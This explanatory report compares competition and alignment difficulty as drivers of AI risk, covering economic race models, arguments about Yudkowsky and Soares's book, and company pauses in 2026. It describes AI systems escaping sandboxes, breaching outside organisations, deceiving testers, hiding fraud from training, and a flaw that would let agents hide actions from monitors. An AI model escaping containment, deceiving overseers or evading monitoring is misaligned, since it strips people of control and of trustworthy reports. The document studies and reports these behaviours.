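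If one of the three companies nevertheless cuts its research share to 0.06% and keeps it there, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as the one a common rule would achieve.

Even this reduction comes mostly from the restrained company itself becoming much less dangerous. If its rivals didn't react, its H would be about 0.06 and each of theirs would be 1.39. The average would be about 0.94, which implies a risk of 61%. The rivals' slowing down therefore lowers the risk by only about four more percentage points. Gan shows that with a smaller prize, rivals might respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

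The estimate also depends on each company contributing a third of the hazard. If the restrained company had been the most careful of the three, its absence would remove less of the hazard.

### Publishing everything

Gan finds one other way to slow companies to the coordinated pace, which is for every company to publish its capability findings as soon as it makes them. All companies are then always equally advanced, so none can get ahead, and each company's research advances the whole industry. A company that contributes a third of the research brings everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as a joint effort would, and adds a third as much hazard. It therefore weighs hazard against gain in the same proportion as the industry would under a common rule, and the hurdle falls to r.

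The result holds only if companies publish all their research immediately. If a company delays publication, it gets a head start, and companies again have some reason to race. They also have a reason to race on any research they keep private. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also see the published findings, and it does not explain what would make companies publish.

An open-weight release falls short of this ideal because a company can publish a finished model while keeping secret the research behind it and the more capable model it is building next. The race model also covers only catastrophes caused by misalignment, so it leaves out harm from people who misuse what the companies publish.

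### What Gan assumes

Gan describes the numbers as an illustrative scenario, not estimates of any company's capabilities or of the risk. The 18 months, the three companies, the 75% risk and the 40% risk with safety cases all come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan uses the 40% figure to set how productive safety research is, and he chooses the contest's strength to produce a 50% research share. The race in the first row of the results is therefore an input, and the model calculates what would happen if competition changed.

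These results depend on the inputs. If arriving early helped half as much, racing companies would take 29 months and the risk would be 49%. If it helped twice as much, they would take less than 15 months and the risk would be 81%. When Gan changes the inputs one at a time, removing the contest as the first step accounts for 69% to 96% of the benefit of a common rule. Some inputs don't work in the model. If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, makes a 50% research share the companies' best choice.

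The common rule in the model is also very strict, allowing companies to use only 0.06% of their computing power for capability research, less than 1/800 of what they use in the race. They still finish within 69 months because their computing power doubles every six months, reaching about 2,900 times its starting level by the end. If that growth slowed or a treaty limited it, the takeoff would last much longer.

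A country with a determined rival might not be able to wait that long. If a common rule can delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the best such rule reduces the risk only to 47%.

The assumption that matters most for the comparison with difficulty is that companies learn about safety while they wait. Gan finds that if they learned nothing, racing companies would not slow down, and a common rule would not make them do so. The pessimist in the simple model of delay and slack is close to this case.

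### Whether danger stops a race

In Gan's model, a more dangerous technology makes each month of delay more valuable, which gives companies a reason to slow down. Other economists disagree about whether that reason can be strong enough to stop a race.

In Tan's model it never is, because the shared danger cancels out of the decision. Suppose a safe system is worth 20 to the company that deploys it first and nothing to its rival. Deployment costs 8, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs each company 100. The first company to deploy expects

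0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 8 = −12

If its rival deploys instead, the company expects −0.2 × 100, or −20. Both options are bad, but deploying first is better by 8. If each company would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, the two figures become −192 and −200, and the difference is still 8.

Tan calls the range of prizes in which companies deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example, it runs from 10 to 35. With the larger catastrophe, it extends to 260, because the prize must be much bigger to make deployment worthwhile.

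The prospect of a worse catastrophe can even encourage a company to hurry if it thinks its own precautions are better than its rival's. Suppose the company in the example believes that its rival's system would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. Deploying first is now better by 18 if a catastrophe means a loss of 100, and by 108 if it means a loss of 1,000. The people most afraid of a disaster would therefore have the strongest reason to race, provided they trusted themselves more than their competitors.

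But Tan compares deploying first only with letting a rival deploy. If neither company deployed, each company's expected payoff would be zero, which is better than −12. He leaves this option out because in his model the race is already under way and each company assumes the other will go ahead. He contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the players choose whether to cooperate before the race starts. In their model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first.

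Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that companies can race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) at an expected loss, but only when the number of companies exceeds a critical level. With fewer companies, building AGI has a positive expected value for them. In the model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and the industry moves resources from safety to speed as more companies enter. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

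Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because each of their two firms can see what the other does and respond. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of a firm's top speed. Profits grow at rate α with a firm's own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. In the simplest version, the hazard is zero while AI stays within what safety research can handle and constant once it goes further. The outcome then depends on two cutoffs:

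lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

The lower cutoff is the profit growth that both firms give up if they advance only as fast as safety research. The upper cutoff is the profit growth that one firm gives up if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms race, because even acting jointly they would prefer the danger to slower growth. If it is above 1, permanent racing is not stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. In one example in this range, a leading firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses only about 1.5% of its expected value, and it would gain if its rival slowed down too.

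However, a high hazard doesn't guarantee that firms will slow down. If AI has advanced far beyond what safety research can handle, waiting for safety to catch up takes too long, and the leading firm keeps racing. Firms in this model are therefore most likely to cooperate while the required delay is still short.

Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about information. When a firm can hide its progress for some time, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. If the hazard is intermediate, the firms may be able to sustain a safe pace only when the hidden period is short. If the hazard is high enough, they can sustain it however long that period lasts.

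The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm that stops developing AI can never restart. If both firms are rational and see each other's decisions immediately, each knows that its rival will also stop once the danger outweighs the profit from going further, so the race ends at a limited level of technology. Both may race until disaster if news of these decisions travels too slowly, or if each firm thinks its rival is likely to be a type that never stops. Faster news can make matters worse for a while, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

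In Tan's model, a company has no reason to wait because its rival will deploy anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival may see a firm slow down and do the same, which can give the firm a reason to wait. Which model fits real companies depends partly on how much they can observe about one another's unreleased systems.

The models also have different implications for a company considering slowing down alone. In Gan's model, competitors respond only weakly to one company's restraint. According to the University of Chicago, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect competitors to slow down too if a company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, and this can leave all the companies better off.

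## Arguments over which of the two matters more

An economist can hold alignment difficulty fixed by choosing a number for it, but people who debate AI risk in prose have to defend a view of how hard alignment really is. Many of them make one of two arguments. In the competition argument, a race causes a catastrophe even though developers could have made their systems safe. In the difficulty argument, alignment is so hard that a race affects only when the catastrophe happens and whose system causes it.

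### A disaster developers knew how to prevent

The competition argument has four premises:

1. A safe version of the system exists at a finite cost.
2. The developer bears this cost, but everyone shares the harm from an unsafe version.
3. At least one capable developer lacks the slack or the will to pay.
4. Nobody can stop that developer.

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* makes a similar argument in reply to Hubinger. The title refers to a chart by the AI researcher Chris Olah of how hard alignment might be, in which building a steam engine is one of the easier levels. Hubinger thinks alignment is about that easy if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can readily detect. He says failure would be particularly embarrassing in that case, and he doesn't expect it. The essay predicts failure unless governments and AI companies start to take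 the risk of extinction more seriously.

Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, but nobody built a steam-powered vehicle until Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot in 1769. Cugnot worked on it for four years, left out the brakes, which no earlier steam machine had needed, and allegedly crashed it into a wall. The author asks readers to imagine doing Cugnot's job when a mistake is fatal.

The essay describes two ways that AI could still cause extinction even if alignment is easy. In the first, a developer aligns a model that is almost powerful enough to be dangerous, then builds a stronger one on which the same methods fail. Minor changes would fix the methods, but the new model deceives its testers and escapes before anyone can make them. In the second, the developer knows how to align the system but rushes, either because it fears a competitor or because its chief executive wants power.

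Only the story of the hurried developer illustrates the competition argument, and even a chief executive without rivals might hurry to gain power. A developer without rivals could also make the mistake in the other story, although it would have more time to proceed in small steps. Hubinger assumed faults that developers can easily detect, but the new model in that story hides its faults from tests that caught its predecessor's. One commenter on the essay suggested that optimists often ask whether people could solve alignment, while pessimists ask whether they will.

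### Whether the owner gets hurt first

The main objection to the competition argument is that a company using a misaligned system will often be its first victim. A participant in an online debate about AI systems that tamper with their own results contrasted this with climate change, where people who burn fossil fuels pass nearly all the damage on to others. The participant thought a misaligned system is more like a dishonest employee or shoddy accounting, which companies already spend money to prevent. If an AI bookkeeper steals from a company, the company will replace it without a regulator's help.

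Customers, courts and regulators also push companies toward safety. Askell and colleagues argue that a dangerous release damages a company's reputation, which matters if it expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years. They also note that the people in companies mostly don't want to hurt anyone, so assuming that a company seeks only profit is a kind of worst case.

These pressures work best on faults that people can see and trace to a company. Another participant in the online debate described how they might fail on hidden faults. In this scenario, companies discover that their AI systems are committing accounting fraud. They train the systems further, penalising any fraud they catch, and detected cases fall. Some systems may only have learned which frauds get caught, but the companies can't tell, and regulators make the same training compulsory. Each company has sensibly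 solved its immediate problem, much as doctors do when they overprescribe antibiotics. The systems then run more and more of the economy until they can do irreversible harm.

The first participant had argued that the systems would have to hide their tampering almost perfectly, because otherwise people would notice some of its effects and become alarmed. The second expected people to treat such cases as imperfections in a method that was still improving. Both could be right about different faults. A fraud that costs a company money every month will probably prompt a serious investigation, but a system that waits until it is powerful causes no monthly losses that would prompt its owner to investigate.

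An AI system's first victim isn't always its owner. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Even when a company would suffer too, its losses may be too small to change its decision. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion believes that its new system has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. If a delay costs $20 billion, a company that cares only about profit will launch. Askell and colleagues warn more generally that companies may give too little weight to disasters they could never pay for. They also expect customers and courts to have little influence if AI advances in sudden leaps, since a company could gain a huge advantage before either had time to react.

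Developers probably fix much of the ordinary misbehaviour of AI systems out of self-interest. The competition argument is most convincing for faults that a careful developer would find and a hurried one would miss. Developers usually repair obvious faults anyway, and more time wouldn't help them find faults that no practical test can reveal. For the same reason, news about the race most affects the estimates of forecasters who think alignment is moderately difficult.

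### The least careful developer

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes four levels of caution in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). The most careful developer wants a less than 1% chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of deployment, and less than 5% if a model tries hard to defeat the safeguards. Shlegeris thinks competition will probably prevent companies from holding themselves to this standard. The second level is a reasonable developer in a great rush, and the third is an unreasonable developer that is incompetent at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it. The least careful developer is fighting an existential war and doesn't mind whether AI or the enemy wins.

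Shlegeris focuses on the unreasonable developer, and imagines that ten of its employees are seriously worried about misalignment. They might get 3% of the company's computing power. They can collect evidence of danger, add safeguards and do alignment research, but only in ways that don't make anyone else's work harder, because the company would drop anything inconvenient. He still thinks ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk.

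He considers two ways the world could come to depend on such a company. A single company could have a clear lead and happen to be irresponsible, which he finds quite plausible. Or many companies could have powerful systems at the same time, in which case he thinks at least some will very likely be careless. In the first case, other companies should do safety research that the leader can adopt. In the second, the ten should concentrate on stopping their own company from causing a disaster, since people elsewhere can do the general research.

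Some commenters thought Shlegeris had overestimated what ten people could do. Rohin Shah replied that almost every useful safety measure affects other people's work, at least in a large company, with the possible exception of monitoring internal AI systems after the fact. He guessed that the ten would get about 0.3% of the computing power, a tenth of Shlegeris's figure, but agreed that they could do useful work with it.

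The disagreement matters because a safe version of an AI system may be possible but require more computing power than a company will give it. If it takes 30% of the company's computing power, an allocation of 3% or 0.3% won't be enough. If it takes 0.2%, ten employees might manage it even at a company whose managers hardly care. Alignment research can therefore weaken the competition argument by reducing the computing power required to an amount the least willing developer will accept.

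The premise that someone lacks slack is also open to dispute. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, says in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the effect of safety work on America's race with China is "too small to matter". If so, American companies could take many precautions without losing it. They might still lack the slack for a two-year repair, or think they do.

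### Stopping the careless developer

A government could stop a careless developer within its own country. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that a company should need a neutral third party to certify its safety before proceeding. He is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation for slowing companies down, but still fairly pessimistic in absolute terms. No international authority has the same power over countries, and Carlsmith isn't sure that creating one would be desirable.

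If a careful company finishes first, its rivals will presumably keep working, and one of them may build an unsafe system a year later. In *Winning arms races*, the essayist Gwern asks what the winner would do about this. An American winner could sabotage China's AI programmes, lobby for military strikes, share its technology, or simply enjoy a year of rapid economic growth before its rival catches up. Gwern suspects that governments will choose whatever is easiest. Unless the winner has a workable plan, finishing first only delays the launch of an unsafe system by a careless developer.

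### When the winner doesn't matter

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the difficulty argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They are worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humanity collectively. Their argument has three main premises:

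1. Present methods don't give an AI system the goals its developers intend.
2. Developers would need far longer to solve this than they could wait during a race.
3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, whoever built it.

*Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the book's website, concludes that it doesn't matter who wins the race or how careful the winner claims to be. In the earlier model, the required delay T is so much longer than the slack S that a few months more or less make no difference.

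Yudkowsky and Soares use the Chernobyl nuclear disaster to illustrate the premise about present methods. The reactor's technology was well understood, and its operators had careful safety manuals, which they neglected. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, AI developers couldn't write such a manual because they don't understand how their systems work internally, so even a more conscientious company would be guessing.

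They predict extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding. But they don't claim that alignment is impossible, and they think eighty more years without a superintelligence might well be enough to solve it.

An earlier essay, *P(doom|AGI) is high* (2023), reached a similar conclusion by counting unsolved problems. It put the chance of doom at about 90% if people build artificial general intelligence, arguing that a method that solves one of the four parts of alignment leaves the others unsolved. But one of those parts was coordination among several developers, so the essay attributes to the difficulty of alignment some of the risk that other people attribute to competition. A commenter also objected that the essay hadn't shown that failing at any one part would probably be fatal even if the others were solved.

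### Whether partial progress is enough

Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking why today's helpful AI systems don't reassure him. Humans evolved a taste for sugary and fatty food that led their ancestors to eat well, but once people invented Oreos and Doritos, the same taste led them to eat badly. Similarly, a small difference between an AI system's goals and its developers' goals may do no harm until the system gains new abilities.

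Good behaviour is still some evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a safe model would pass a certain test 99% of the time and an unsafe one 95% of the time. Someone who starts at even odds should put the probability that the model is unsafe at 49% if it passes and 83% if it fails. After a hundred independent passes, the probability falls below 2%. But if the flaw can't appear until the model has abilities it doesn't yet have, safe and unsafe models will do equally well on today's tests, and passing them is no evidence of safety. Soares's position depends on how many dangerous flaws stay hidden in this way.

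Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, questions the comparison between AI training and evolution, because engineers can pause training, examine the system and try new tests, whereas nobody supervised evolution. He also thinks developers might use AI systems to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI system able to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust, and that humans couldn't tell which of its proposed solutions were right. Kraus finds it hard to rule out an intermediate stage, in which a system is clever enough to contribute useful ideas and safe enough to use.

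The disagreement is partly about how suddenly dangerous systems will arrive. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can correct small failures and apply what they learn to the next one. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers can only practise safely on AI that is too weak to kill them, and that methods that work on weak systems may fail on the first strong one. Kraus says they don't make clear why they expect such a sharp divide between weak and strong systems.

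In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander makes a similar complaint about the book's scenario, in which an AI system called Sable becomes much more capable through a new technique that runs it on many more chips at once. He thinks the technique conveniently turns a world of gradually improving AI systems into one where a single system suddenly becomes dangerous. He says Yudkowsky and Soares should have spent more time justifying this jump if their conclusion depends on it.

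*Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* says that its concerns don't depend on whether progress is fast or slow. It guesses that machine intelligence has thresholds, but expects partial alignment to be catastrophic even if it doesn't. That expectation is hard to assess because "partial" can mean many things. An AI that obeys its developers except when they try to switch it off could be lethal, while one that sometimes exaggerates its own success might still do useful alignment research.

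Some critics also doubt that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* claims that humanity can survive it. Kraus points out that better security could make it harder for a system to steal its own parameters or get into a biology laboratory, and that people might have billions of other AI systems on their side. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to steer those systems either, so the systems might cooperate with one another instead of with people.

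If Kraus is right about any of this, the race still matters, because gradual progress takes time and a developer with a year to spare can correct more failures than one with a month. A company worried about its rivals may also neglect security. The difficulty argument therefore works only if alignment is hard and the extra safety work a developer could do without a race would hardly reduce the risk.

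### Competition and the chance of a halt

Even if every racing developer would fail to make the system safe, competition could still decide whether anyone builds it. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban, which would require the competitors to stop. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that countries would have no reason to race if their leaders understood that winning meant death. But they think a country might defect if it believed superintelligence had a 95% chance of bringing it great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone.

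Carlsmith uses an example to show why the odds matter. Country A thinks extinction is 50% likely if it builds superintelligence first and 60% likely if country B does. If people survive, the winner will shape the world order. If neither country rushes, the risk is 10%, and the resulting order lies somewhere between the ones each country would have chosen.

Let A value its own preferred order at 1, B's at b and extinction at 0, and suppose the compromise is halfway between. If B is going to rush, A's expected value is 0.5 from getting there first and 0.4b from letting B win. A will therefore rush as long as it prefers its own order. If B holds back, A still gets 0.5 from rushing, but holding back gives it

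0.9 × (1 + b)/2

This is more than 0.5 whenever b is above 1/9. A would therefore race against a patient rival only if it thought B's world order was less than a ninth as good as its own.

Carlsmith compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates. Many people instead describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. A stag hunt is more hopeful because each country will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. But two countries can still end up racing merely because each expects the other to.

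A leader who thinks the danger is small has less reason to wait. Suppose the country with 95% odds of success believes that waiting would reduce the risk of extinction from 5% to 1%. It would prefer mutual restraint only if b were above about 0.92, meaning that it liked its rival's world order almost as much as its own. If it instead believed that the risk was 99% from rushing and 10% from waiting, it would prefer restraint whatever it thought of its rival. Convincing governments that alignment is hard can therefore make a race less likely, even without any progress on alignment itself.

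But governments first have to be convinced of the danger. Carlsmith warns that a country that isn't convinced may rush ahead no matter what its rival does, and may not even want an agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main obstacle to stopping is that leaders don't recognise the danger. They accept that some governments may never recognise it, so they want monitoring and, as a last resort, military force against a country that insists on proceeding.

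The draft treaty outlined in MIRI's *Summary* would require countries to monitor any training that takes more than 10²² basic arithmetic operations and prohibit any that takes more than 10²⁴. The limit for further training of an existing model would be 10²³. Member countries would not have to enforce the ban on others, but they would have to assist reasonable efforts to do so, or at least not hinder them.

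Alexander doesn't doubt that the major countries could enforce a ban once they all agreed to it, since they have done so with other weapons. He wishes the book had said more about how to get them to agree. The best plan he finds there is for governments to say publicly that they are open to a treaty, and for everyone else to spread the warning through ordinary politics. If that fails because each country fears falling behind, competition will have contributed to the catastrophe, even though no country could have prevented it by winning the race.

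### What should change each side's mind

Imagine that a company with a poor safety record runs a test that no law required and discovers that its new model conceals some of its aims. Customers love the model, and a rival is three months behind, but the company holds the model back for six months to repair it. Its rivals do the same when they find the fault in their own models. This should make someone who accepts the competition argument less worried, because even a careless developer delayed a popular model to repair a hidden fault. Similar behaviour from the most careful company would be weaker evidence, since the argument depends on how the least careful company behaves.

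The same person should not change their mind if researchers announce a reliable alignment method that takes a year to apply, because the competition argument already assumes that a safe version is possible with extra time or money. They should reconsider if the method takes only an afternoon, since hardly any company would refuse to use it.

The most useful evidence for someone who holds the difficulty argument would come from methods that keep working as AI systems become more capable. Researchers could secretly train a harmful goal into a model and ask a second team to find and remove it. If the second team's unmodified methods kept succeeding on several generations of much stronger models, the required delay would probably be shorter than Yudkowsky and Soares think. They could reply that none of the models was strong enough to kill the researchers. But if repeated success didn't change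 their estimate at all, it is hard to see what would, other than building a superintelligence and surviving.

Someone who thinks safety requires decades should not change their estimate of what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence when a rival cuts the leader's advantage from twelve months to three, because both leads are far too short. They might expect the catastrophe sooner, and they should raise their overall estimate of its probability if the news makes a treaty less likely.

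### Positions in between

Many people who take the risk seriously accept parts of both arguments. Alexander puts his own catastrophe estimate below 25% and calls himself a "boring moderate". He expects many competing AI systems to improve gradually over years, which would give companies some time to find and study dangerous behaviour. But he struggles to put the chance of the full disaster within the next decade below 5–10%, because a lower figure would require too many uncertain assumptions to turn out well. He favours making AI companies more transparent, studying how AI systems form goals, and helping more responsible companies such as Anthropic stay in the race.

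Helping responsible companies is a good idea only if their greater care makes catastrophe less likely. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises an earlier worry of Alexander's, that a campaign against AI would mostly discourage careful companies and let reckless ones get there first. The worry is reasonable under the competition argument, because a careful company might pay for the safe version, but under the difficulty argument a careful company would fail too. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accordingly describes even the more cautious companies as reckless.

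In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, Kelsey Piper agrees with about half of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. She thinks humans would have no chance against a superintelligence with its own long-term goals, and likens human containment plans to five-year-olds plotting to steal cookies. But she doesn't think the book proves that every superintelligence must have such goals, and it left her unsure whether developers could shape them. She guesses that current projects will produce AI that surpasses humans in some respects but isn't generally superintelligent. She still thinks no company should be trying to build superintelligence, but doubts the world will give up the promised benefits without proof that the danger is real and close.

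Carlsmith wants both restraint and technical research. Even if AI systems do most of the alignment work, he says, they will need time to do it, so he wants governments and companies to develop the means to slow down if the evidence gets worse. In his view, people who reject restraint while admitting that survival might require it are planning to die in the cases where it does. But he disagrees with campaigners who want safety researchers to abandon technical work and focus almost entirely on slowing AI down. An international halt could concentrate power too much or give authoritarian governments an advantage, and he thinks these dangers might sometimes outweigh its benefits even while a significant risk from misaligned AI remains.

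## What companies have done under competitive pressure

The competition argument assumes that at least one capable developer won't delay its system long enough to make it safe. An experiment with volunteers gives some idea of how people behave when safety slows them down. The policies and recent conduct of AI companies are more direct evidence, although much of it comes from the companies themselves.

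### A race between volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied 338 people who played a simple race game online in pairs. Each participant played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so the average race lasted nine rounds. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

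Each round, players who chose Safe also earned 1 point against a Safe opponent and 0.6 against an Unsafe one. Players who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 points against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one. But players who won or tied after choosing Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

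Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the race lasts nine rounds. Two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each, 9 from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins by half a step and earns 110.4 points, with a 10% risk of losing them, for an expected payoff of about 99. Choosing Unsafe in all nine rounds would reduce the expected payoff to about 12. Even at the highest risk, then, a player can gain by choosing Unsafe once, though not by choosing it every round.

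Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people more willing to take risks would choose Unsafe more often. The results supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns, but patterns found this way are weaker evidence because some appear by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players copied their opponents. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were level with their opponent, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were almost twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The effect of falling behind was less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe next. This association was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113) in an analysis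 that ignored players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again were slightly lower the further behind a player was.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would play alone. Unsafe development also earned more points in every round, so some participants may have chosen it for the points rather than to win the race.

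The setback hurt only the winner, which is the largest difference from an AI catastrophe. A losing player had nothing to fear from the winner's carelessness or their own. If the setback had wiped out both players' earnings, they might have been more careful, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, or the shared danger might have made no difference, as in Tan's.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models, to say that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. Fortune (2025) reported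 that the provision drew criticism when the framework came out.

The clause makes some sense for deliberate misuse. If criminals can already plan an attack with a rival's unprotected model, a second unprotected model adds less danger. The clause makes less sense for loss of control, because each misaligned system can escape on its own. OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions apply.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic now separates the precautions it plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes safety goals,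 which it calls nonbinding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

Anthropic's main public argument was about competition. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's warning that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

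Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation in its announcement. It said it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also said that American politics had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. For example, RAND, a research institute, says it is "currently not possible" to reach a standard of security that would stop top-priority operations by the most capable hackers.

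Critics replied that a commitment is most useful when it is inconvenient to keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless, and ask why any other company should make one if Anthropic can't.

Competition was not the only reason for the change, since even a company without rivals might find the strictest security impossible. But the original pledge required Anthropic to stop if it couldn't build the safeguards. Anthropic says it had met the previous set of requirements, mainly for preventing chemical and biological misuse, "at reasonable costs". That alignment tax was fairly small, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to accept an unlimited one before the promise was tested.

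### Pauses after AI systems escaped

OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless paused some of their work. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on models meant for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

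OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. The pause probably delayed that launch by weeks at most. A few days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

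On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Training environments are the simulated tasks a model practises on during reinforcement learning. Anthropic did not estimate the cost of the interruption.

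OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company suspended both training and internal use of its frontier models until 1 October. During the pause, it strengthened its defences and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, some of which let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet.

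One flaw was in Brotli, a common tool for compressing data, so the repairs also protected other companies. But the repairs may not have been complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

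In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says the model had performed worse in safety tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. OpenAI lost a product launch, though it could still sell GPT-6 Astra. Unlike in the two training pauses, OpenAI was responding to a test result and not to an escape.

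A developer that shelves a release may still use the model internally. The escapes in July and September both involved systems that OpenAI was testing or training internally. A company that releases less but trains as fast as before could therefore face the same danger.

### Asking for a common rule

People in the industry have mostly asked for restraint that applies to everyone. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development, as Willison reports. The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. More than a fifth signed anonymously.

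The letter's signatories acknowledged that no company could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Their employers didn't object. Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Critics quoted by The AI Daily Brief suspected the companies of seeking favourable rules, and pointed out that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could, in theory, stop themselves.

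The letter is good evidence that many insiders think competition leaves them too little time. It is weaker evidence that they are right. It asked for the means to slow down but committed nobody to using them, so a company that was unwilling to slow down could endorse it as easily as one that was unable to.

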